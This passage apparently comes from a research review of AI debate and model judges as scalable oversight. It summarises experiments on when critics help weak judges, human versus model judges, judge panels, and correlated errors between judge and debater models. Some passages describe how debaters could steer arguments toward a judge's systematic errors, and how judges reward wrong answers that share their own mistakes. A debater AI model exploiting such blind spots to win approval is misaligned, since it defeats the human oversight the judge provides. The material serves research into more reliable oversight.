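Elasky and colleagues also hide nothing from the judge. It reads a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle together with the proposer's solution, and decides whether the solution is correct. There were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. The judge gave its verdict under four conditions:

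1. It saw the solution alone.
2. It also read the proposer's defence of the solution (open consultancy).
3. It saw the solution and the critic's opening assessment.
4. It read a full debate, with two rounds of speeches from each side.

The game isn't zero-sum, because both players can win if the solution is right and the critic agrees with it. A critic that objects to a correct solution loses, so it has an incentive to get the answer right instead of objecting for the sake of it.

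Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the solutions are correct. About 74 of every 100 programs by Qwen3.5-122B work. A judge that accepted all of them would be 74 per cent accurate and useless as a source of reward. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1. For one kind of verdict, such as "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m),

where h is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, f the number of correct ones it rejects, and m the number of wrong ones it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for "correct". The judge that accepts everything gets about 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

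With this pair of models, the judge accepted 16 of the 26 wrong programs after consultancy and about 9 after a debate. It rejected three or four correct programs either way. The F1 score for "incorrect" was higher after debate than after consultancy, rising from about 0.51 to 0.74. The score for "correct" rose from 0.88 to 0.92, and macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.83.

The table gives the results for all five pairs, with gains in hundredths of macro-F1. False acceptances are wrong solutions that the judge accepted, as a share of all solutions. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

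| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | False acceptances, consultancy → debate | Judge checks for itself, consultancy → debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
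| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped three pairs. For the other two, the experiment was too small to rule out a gain of up to three to five points.

If the verdicts are used as rewards, false acceptances matter most, because each one rewards the model for a wrong answer and reinforces flawed reasoning. A false rejection withholds a reward the model had earned, which also does some harm but doesn't train it towards a mistake. In the three pairs that gained, debate removed between a third and a little over half of the false acceptances and added hardly any false rejections.

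### What separated the pairs that gained

The judge's own skill at the task doesn't explain why debate helped some judges and not others. Gemini 3 Flash solves only one puzzle in eight, a far lower share than gpt-oss-20B solves of its programming problems, yet debate helped Gemini and not gpt-oss-20B. The gap between checking and solving doesn't explain it either. Elasky and colleagues found that checking was easier than solving for the debater in all five pairs, including the two where debate did nothing. The assumption that judging is easier than debating rests on a similar idea, and those two pairs show that debate can fail even when that idea holds.

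Two other conditions did separate the pairs that gained from those that didn't. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution. In the pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within about three points of the critic's own. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, or slightly worse, so the judge had nothing to gain from hearing it.

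The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program wrongly treated any s of at least n as possible. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through the sample inputs from the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge derived this itself, made up a test with n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the program would wrongly report that such a tree exists, and rejected the program.

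The gpt-oss-20B judge behaved very differently on another problem. The program printed 4 for the input 0, where the right answer was 1, and the critic pointed out this exact case. The judge responded with a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for 0 and printing 1, then accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. This model did its own checking in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 16 per cent after the critic's opening alone and 31 per cent after a debate, when it mostly summarised the two other models' opinions.

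This explanation rests on only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the data can't show whether either failure alone would be enough to spoil a debate. The model Claude Opus scored how much checking each judge did, and no person verified a sample of its scores. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test both conditions on a small labelled sample before they rely on debate. That seems sensible, but labels are hard to get for the tasks that need debate most.

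Part of the gain on code also came from the wording of the judge's instructions. Instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own failing example sometimes led the judge to invent bugs in correct programs. With simpler instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did much better after consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 as the more reliable figure. They didn't repeat the check on the puzzles, so the gains there may be too high as well.

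The rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three pairs that gained from debate, judges gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate on 94 to 99 per cent of problems. For the larger Qwen pair, the full debate used about twice as many tokens (words or parts of words) and cost nearly three times as much. The theory relies on many rounds, but here one critique was usually enough, perhaps because the judge could check the whole solution once it knew where to look.

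### When the judge is as good as the critic

The first condition is a problem for a judge of similar capability. If judge and critic are the same model with the same information, the critic will usually be about as good at spotting wrong solutions as the judge already is, so the judge can learn little from it.

Elasky and colleagues tested something close to this. They took the finished debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B and replaced the smaller judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself. The scores are macro-F1:

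| What the judge sees | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The stronger judge does much better than the weaker one in consultancy, where there is no critic, but no better in debate. The advantage of debate over consultancy therefore shrinks from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, it shrinks from 7.3 points to 1.9, which could be chance.

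With a critic's help, the smaller model gives better verdicts than the larger one gives alone. The benefit is smaller when the judge and critic are equally capable, but the critic's opening still adds 4.6 points to what the larger judge achieves with the solution alone. A second look by the same model may catch a few errors that the first missed, as long as it doesn't repeat the same mistakes. Nobody gave the judge a second attempt of its own for comparison, so it's unclear whether the critic adds anything beyond the extra attempt.

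### The same debates before people and models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct comparison of human and model judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One topic was supersonic aircraft, and a person who believes that none has ever existed will tend to give wrong answers to more specific questions about them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three short turns each, and every judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

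The 507 human participants were spread across five conditions, and each saw only one debate or consultancy. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. In a third condition, Carro and colleagues tested whether the debate had changed people's broader view by asking a different question about the same topic afterwards. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after, but the difference could be due to chance.

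The human gain is less impressive than it sounds. People in the basic debate condition started well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so a debate that only made them unsure would also have raised their score. The percentages imply that there were only about 90 of them, and with a group that small, 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve.

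Most of the large models could already give the right answers. To create judges that were wrong, Carro and colleagues also ran versions with an injected belief, in which the prompt told about half the judges to hold a true general view of the topic and the rest to hold a false one. The figures are percentages of right answers, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | No injected belief, before → after debate | Injected belief, before → after debate |
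| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

All three small open models judged worse after a debate when they had no injected belief. Only Gemma-3-4B's decline, from 72.3 per cent to 47.5, was statistically significant.

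The paper's title claims more than this table supports. Debate significantly helped only one large model that judged from its own knowledge and two that had an injected belief. A model that starts at 85 or 90 per cent accuracy has little room to improve and many right answers that a debate could change to wrong ones. Even after the debate, all five large models without an injected belief were far more accurate than the people. If the aim is correct verdicts on these questions, the models are the better judges, and most of them could judge without the debate.

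The injected beliefs leave room for the judge's accuracy to improve, but they are an odd substitute for real ones. The prompt asked the model to answer authentically from its assigned point of view, and to change its mind if the debate gave good reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have followed the first instruction. When it held a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 per cent to 8.1 per cent after the debate, and when it held a true one, its accuracy rose slightly. It may have been playing a stubborn character. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that they wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them, and that the gap in ability between Opus 4.5 and the larger judges was narrow.

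### Panels of judges

Several judges might do better than one unreliable judge, and this appeared to work for people. In a new analysis of answers they had already collected from human judges, Carro and colleagues grouped the answers and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among people after the debate did not raise accuracy further, and neither did discussion with two models.

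The model panels had three or seven members, all with injected beliefs. The true belief had a majority of one in half of the panels, and the false belief had a majority of one in the rest. Panels that kept to their majority view would therefore score about 50 per cent, and most panels stayed near that. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5 to 53.8 per cent with a simple vote and from 52.5 to 55.3 per cent with a weighted one, but neither change was significant. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

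Making the copies discuss the case until they agreed reduced accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, mostly because discussion led panels with a correct majority to abandon the right answer. When the copies did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1 per cent of the time and judges in the majority 8.2 per cent. In panels of three copies, minority judges who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong (25.8 against 17.7 per cent), although the evidence for this difference is weak.

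Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but lowered it slightly in panels of seven copies of one model. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority gave way more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds in their prompts, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone. They didn't try voting in mixed panels, although voting takes less computation than discussion and worked best for people.

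### Letting the debaters change their minds

Standard debate makes both sides defend their answers to the end, even after a convincing refutation. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops this rule. Two different models answer a question, and if they disagree, they discuss it for up to five turns. In each turn, both name the crux (the premise or step that the disagreement depends on) and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop once they agree. A weaker judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

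The comparison used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at the start. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered 19.6 per cent correctly by themselves and 49.2 per cent after a debate. After double consultancy, in which the models do not reply to each other, they answered 57.0 per cent correctly, so letting the models argue with each other lowered accuracy here. Disagreement resolution did best, at 62.1 per cent.

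However, the judge contributed almost nothing to this result. The two models eventually agreed on at least 96 per cent of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1 per cent therefore mainly measures how often discussion led the two models to the right answer. Always using the answer of the better model in each pair, with no discussion or judge, would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time.

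Debate helped stronger judges more than disagreement resolution did. For one pair of debaters, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two. These differences are small, but their direction makes sense, because a judge has to follow the argument to learn from a live dispute, and is otherwise better off if the experts settle it first.

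Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly trying to find the answer, and argue that a dishonest model would be a problem for debate too. But in debate an opponent still has a reason to object, while disagreement resolution rewards the two models for agreeing. If they agree on something false, the judge has no dispute to examine.

### Why the results conflict

The largest differences between these experiments come from how much the judge could have worked out alone. A judge that can't see the story starts at chance, and almost any honest quotation helps it. A judge that sees everything gains only if the debaters are better than it at the exact question it has to decide. This condition held for the small Qwen judge on code but not for most of the large models on Carro and colleagues' science questions. The explanation also fits the two tests in which the judge was the same model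 as the debaters and saw everything they saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse, and Qwen3.5-122B gained a few points at most.

A wide gap in ability between debaters and judge isn't enough for debate to help, though. Gemma models were among the weakest judges in both *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and the October 2026 experiment, and they lost accuracy in each. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is intermediate, so that the debaters know better but the judge can still check them. Their human judges don't fit this neatly, since they gained accuracy even though the gap was presumably widest for them. Gemini 3 Flash doesn't fit either, if the gap means the difference in puzzles solved. Whether the judge does its own checking, which Elasky and colleagues measured, seems to matter more than any overall ranking of ability.

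Whether debate appears to help can depend on the baseline. Debate nearly always beats a consultant randomly assigned to a side. It beats an unaided judge much less reliably, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiment it lost to double consultancy. Results also depend on the roles the AI systems are given. The largest gains without hidden information came from a critic that could agree with a correct answer. In the other experiments, one debater always had to argue for something false, so a judge that started out right had to resist that argument.

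Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also produce a spurious result. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, on a programming benchmark called BigCodeBench, debate seemed to raise the judge's rate of false acceptances from 30 to 90 per cent. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the benchmark. An automated review flagged problems in 57 per cent of its 1,140 tasks, including tests that fail a program for doing what the instructions ask. In one task, the instructions say to count both the first and the last day of a period, but the test requires a total one day lower. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge accepted them, but this counted as a false acceptance because the programs failed the test.

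## Do the judge and the debaters miss the same errors?

A debate before an AI judge can end in the wrong verdict even if every model argues honestly, because the debaters and the judge may share a false belief. Suppose they all learned that every fourth year is a leap year, and a proposer writes a calendar program on that basis. The program includes 29 February 2100, but 2100 isn't a leap year, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

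This error can survive the debate in two ways. If the critic also relies on the four-year rule, it raises no objection, and 2100 never comes up. If the critic does account for the exception, it will point it out, but a judge that is confident in the four-year rule may dismiss the objection as a mistake. Either way, the judge approves the program, and in training the proposer is rewarded for it. Only the first case is a shared blind spot in the full sense, because there the judge and both debaters are all disposed to make the same error.

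A model can miss an error without having a blind spot for it. In the tree-building problem from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic was a copy of the proposer, so the same model made the mistake as proposer and found it as critic. In the paper's other example, the judge rejected a correct objection because it had misread the program. It probably held no false belief about the subject, and might have read the program correctly on a second try.

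### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose a judge misses 20 per cent of flaws. If each miss is random, every new reading of the same answer has another chance of finding the flaw, and a majority vote over nine readings misses only about 2 per cent. But if the judge always misses the same fifth of flaws, nine readings still miss 20 per cent. Repetition therefore reduces random errors but not systematic ones. According to *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, both UK AISI and Anthropic identify systematic error in human judges as a weak point of debate. A model judge has the same weakness, and the debaters may also have learned their mistakes from the same sources as the judge.

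Two different models usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Let p be the share of flaws that each of them misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. By definition, the correlation is

ρ = (share both miss − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

so the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the judge and the critic each miss 20 per cent of flaws (p = 0.2) and their errors are independent, the share that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, that share rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12 per cent. The judge then catches only 40 per cent of the flaws the critic misses, down from 80 per cent with independent errors.

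These figures cover only the flaws that nobody raises. At ρ = 0.5, the critic finds another 8 per cent of flaws that the judge would have missed alone. If the judge rejected the critic's objection in a quarter of those cases (an invented figure), another 2 per cent of flaws would survive, for a total of 14 per cent. If it rejected all of them, the total would be 20 per cent, the same as without a critic.

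Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for two models with different error rates, p₁ and p₂:

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The rate at which both models err can never exceed the lower of their two error rates. If one errs 10 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, both will err in 0.5 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, but the rate could be as high as 5 per cent if they are not. A developer that knows only how accurate its judge and critic are therefore can't tell, within a factor of ten, how often both will err.

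### Measuring how alike two models' errors are

Simply counting how often two models agree exaggerates their similarity, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models with 90 per cent accuracy will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

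k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies, acc₁ × acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂).

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right, and there are 12 questions that both get wrong. Both are right on 72, so c_obs is (72 + 12) / 100 = 0.84. Chance agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The error consistency is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which equals the correlation ρ, as it always does when the two models are equally accurate.

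Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found two faults in this measure. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Their replacement is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, which has the same form:

κ = (c′_obs − c′_exp) / (1 − c′_exp).

To get c′_obs for one multiple-choice question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. This is the chance that they would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is c′_obs. The chance term is

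c′_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × (average of 1 / (number of options − 1)),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. If one model gives two options 49 and 51 per cent and the other gives them 51 and 49, a comparison of their top answers finds complete disagreement, while CAPA counts the question as agreement of about one half.

The difference between the measures is easy to see in the example with 100 questions. Suppose each question has four options and the models are always certain. Then c′_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or about 0.653, and the result depends on how often the models gave the same wrong answer to the 12 questions that both failed:

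| Same wrong answer | Error consistency | CAPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On all 12 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| On 4, as guessing would give | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| On none | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The first row is the dangerous case for a judge that marks answers as right or wrong. A judge that believes a different falsehood will still reject the wrong answer, though for a bad reason.

CAPA's chance term assumes that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. Real questions often have one tempting wrong option, so unrelated models may pick it together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead estimate chance for each question from the wrong answers of all the other models in their study. This is a better test of whether two particular models are unusually alike. But in oversight, if the debater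 and the judge both pick the tempting option, the wrong answer is rewarded even if every other model would have picked it too.

### Judges reward the mistakes they would have made

Goel and colleagues compared 9 judge models with 39 other models on 8,707 hard questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers 14 subjects. Each model answered the questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers gave the CAPA scores and a true measure of accuracy. Each judge marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

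All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. One judge from the Qwen2.5 family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41. Accuracy could have explained this pattern, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and statistically significant for all nine. The correlation tended to be stronger for smaller judges.

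*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows why this happens when a judge has only its own answers to go by. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. In the paper's data, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They scored stronger models less generously, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. Scalable oversight is concerned with these stronger models. A critic might persuade the judge to correct its mistake, but only if the critic doesn't share it.

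Kim and colleagues also used two public leaderboards to measure how often models make the same mistakes. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. One pair on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated connection.

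Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. After adjusting for these factors, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models still agreed more often when wrong, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. If the trend continues, models will become less useful as checks on each other as they become more capable. Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys may explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, good models that give the correct answer all appear to make the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its real ones disappear.

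Experiments on newer models still find substantial correlation between their errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. In a wider test, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. That is 5.2 per cent, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that Chen's statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Some of the 17 may be errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make every model look wrong.

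Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, three models might answer four equally common types of question. If all three fail on the first type and a different one fails alone on each of the other types, every model fails half the time, the correlation between any two is zero, and all three fail together on a quarter of questions. If no model fails on the first type and a different pair fails on each of the other types, the error rates and correlations are the same, but the three never fail together.

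### A judge from another developer

Using a judge from a different company might reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps by having 15 open-weight models from five families decide whether fixed statements were true. In their main comparison, they read the verdicts with probes, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

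The formula for joint errors shows why the gain is so small. If both models err 20 per cent of the time, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 should reduce joint errors from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. If the new judge errs 25 per cent of the time, joint errors are still about 9.5 per cent. A developer that replaces a good judge with a slightly worse one from elsewhere could therefore lose most of the benefit of less correlated errors.

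*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, models were more useful for checking solutions from other model families than for checking their own solutions or those of related models. The paper measures usefulness by verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems. A verifier that accepts 54 of the correct solutions and 12 of the 40 wrong ones leaves a set that is 82 per cent correct, a gain of 22 points. If it accepted 32 of the wrong ones instead, the gain would be only 3 points.

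More capable models had a larger advantage in checking work from other model families, but they were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or models in their own family. This may be partly because they already check their work while solving the problem. The Qwen3 models did so in 96 per cent of their outputs, so a second check by the same model would find little more. Models may also favour their own work.

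The models had different tasks in the two studies, which probably accounts for much of the conflict. Gorbett and colleagues used statements that none of the models had written. Lu and colleagues had verifiers read solutions that a model had just produced, so the wrong solutions contained errors that the solver had accepted. A verifier from the same family is likely to accept them too. Debate resembles the second task, so the results of Lu and colleagues are probably the better guide to it.

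Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a setup close to ordinary code review. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Reviews by two new sessions of Opus 4.6 had an overlap of 52 per cent, compared with 37 to 46 per cent when one of the two reviewers was a model from another developer. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 per cent.

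However, the difference between the mixed pair and two reviews by GPT-5.4 wasn't statistically significant, so the benefit may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Adding a review by a cheaper model from another developer helped no more than a second review by the original model. Planted errors are also a weak test of blind spots, because they aren't the writing model's own mistakes and it has no particular reason to overlook them.

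### A different kind of judge

If models from different companies are too similar, a judge that works in a different way might do better. One such judge is a decision model, which reads a piece of work and a question about it, then returns a probability for each permitted answer. It writes no text and shows no reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The comparison used about 5,000 judgments that people had already made on material such as essays and chatbot replies.

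Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors in which a decision model was most confident, taking 12 from each of seven sets of ratings. The language models repeated 96.0 per cent of Jev's confident errors and 86.5 per cent of the Decider's. The researchers estimated that independent judges would repeat 50.3 and 47.9 per cent, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human label. Larger models from the three companies still repeated 94.8 and 79.8 per cent.

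These overlaps limit how much accuracy a cascade can add. In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to an expensive one. This saves money because the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models. But with the original three language models as the second stage, no cascade that started with either decision model beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. The first stage doesn't pass on its confident errors, and the second stage would have repeated most of them if it had.

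Some of these "errors" are doubtful. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the judges' instructions, in which case all the judges would differ from the human labels in the same way without sharing any false belief. The Decider isn't wholly separate from the other judges either. Perplexity built it from a Qwen language model, and its training code uses a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of the examples, so it could have inherited the same views even though its output takes a different form.

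Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they compared probes with the models' written verdicts. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to answer "yes", pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3 per cent of false statements in writing and 9.1 per cent according to the probes. The joint rate fell because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the written ones (0.28 against 0.25).

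### Showing the judge more evidence

If a judge applies the four-year rule, someone can show it the official definition of a leap year instead of replacing it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that such evidence can matter more than the choice of judge. In one example, a user asks an AI assistant the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they don't contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found no fault with it in three attempts. When given the passages too, the same judge identified a price per square foot in one of them.

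On a benchmark of claims with source documents, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of ten or more scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it.

In another test, a judge that saw only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source found 98 per cent as many errors as it did with the full text. This suits debate, because debaters can pick out the relevant passage for the judge, as they did with quotations in the story experiments of Khan and colleagues. Some kinds of evidence did harm, though. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article removed 82 per cent of the precision the judge had gained from the article, and a plausible but unrelated document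 increased false alarms.

Where evidence exists, it is probably the most promising of these remedies, because it can correct a false belief without requiring another model that doesn't share the belief. But no reliable source answers some questions, such as whether a new research plan is sound, and two models may misread the same passage in the same way. The judges in Kumar and colleagues' study got about a fifth of the claims wrong even with the source in front of them.

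### How many judges is a panel worth?

A panel of judges reduces random error, and the same mathematics shows how much of that benefit correlation takes away. Count each wrong vote as 1 and each right vote as 0, and let ε be each judge's error rate. A single vote has a variance of ε(1 − ε), and the average of n independent votes has that variance divided by n. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, then, as *SLMJury* (2026) sets out, the variance of the average is

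ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The extra term comes from the pairs. Each of the n judges has n − 1 colleagues whose errors tend to coincide with its own. To find how many independent judges would give the same variance, set this expression equal to ε(1 − ε) / m and solve for m:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Seven judges with ρ = 0.5 count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent judges. As the number of judges grows, this value approaches 1/ρ = 2, so no number of such judges can count as more than two independent ones.

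| Judges on the panel | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.77 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Two of these columns use measured values. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be equivalent to roughly two independent forecasters, and the three models to little more than one.

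Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member alone. Nine judges of the same quality who erred independently would have reached about 94 per cent. On two similar tasks the panel did worse than its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of items, whereas unanimous errors would have been extremely rare if the judges had erred independently. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

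Errors also coincide when items are hard for everyone, but Kohli found that difficulty for human raters explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall on the main task. By the same formula, panels of people had about twice as many effective members as the AI panel. This comparison is somewhat biased in favour of people, because Kohli drew the human votes for each item at random from a pool, which removes the effect of any habits that particular raters have across items, and used the majority answer of the same pool as the right answer.

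Other panels have done little better than a single judge. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 for the best single judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes from a small Qwen model instead of one raised its accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. For panels of this kind, a prediction that assumed independent votes was typically off by about 8 percentage points, while one that allowed for correlation was off by less than 1.

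Panels can also make matters worse. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI argues that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards them. Voudouris suggests a jury of human judges as a partial remedy, but warns that it helps only if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If they share a bias, voting may amplify it. For instance, if a certain type of argument misleads each of seven jurors 60 per cent of the time, a majority will be wrong 71 per cent of the time, even if the jurors are misled independently. The measured correlations suggest that the problem is especially bad for AI juries, and the model panels that Carro and colleagues tested brought no significant improvement.

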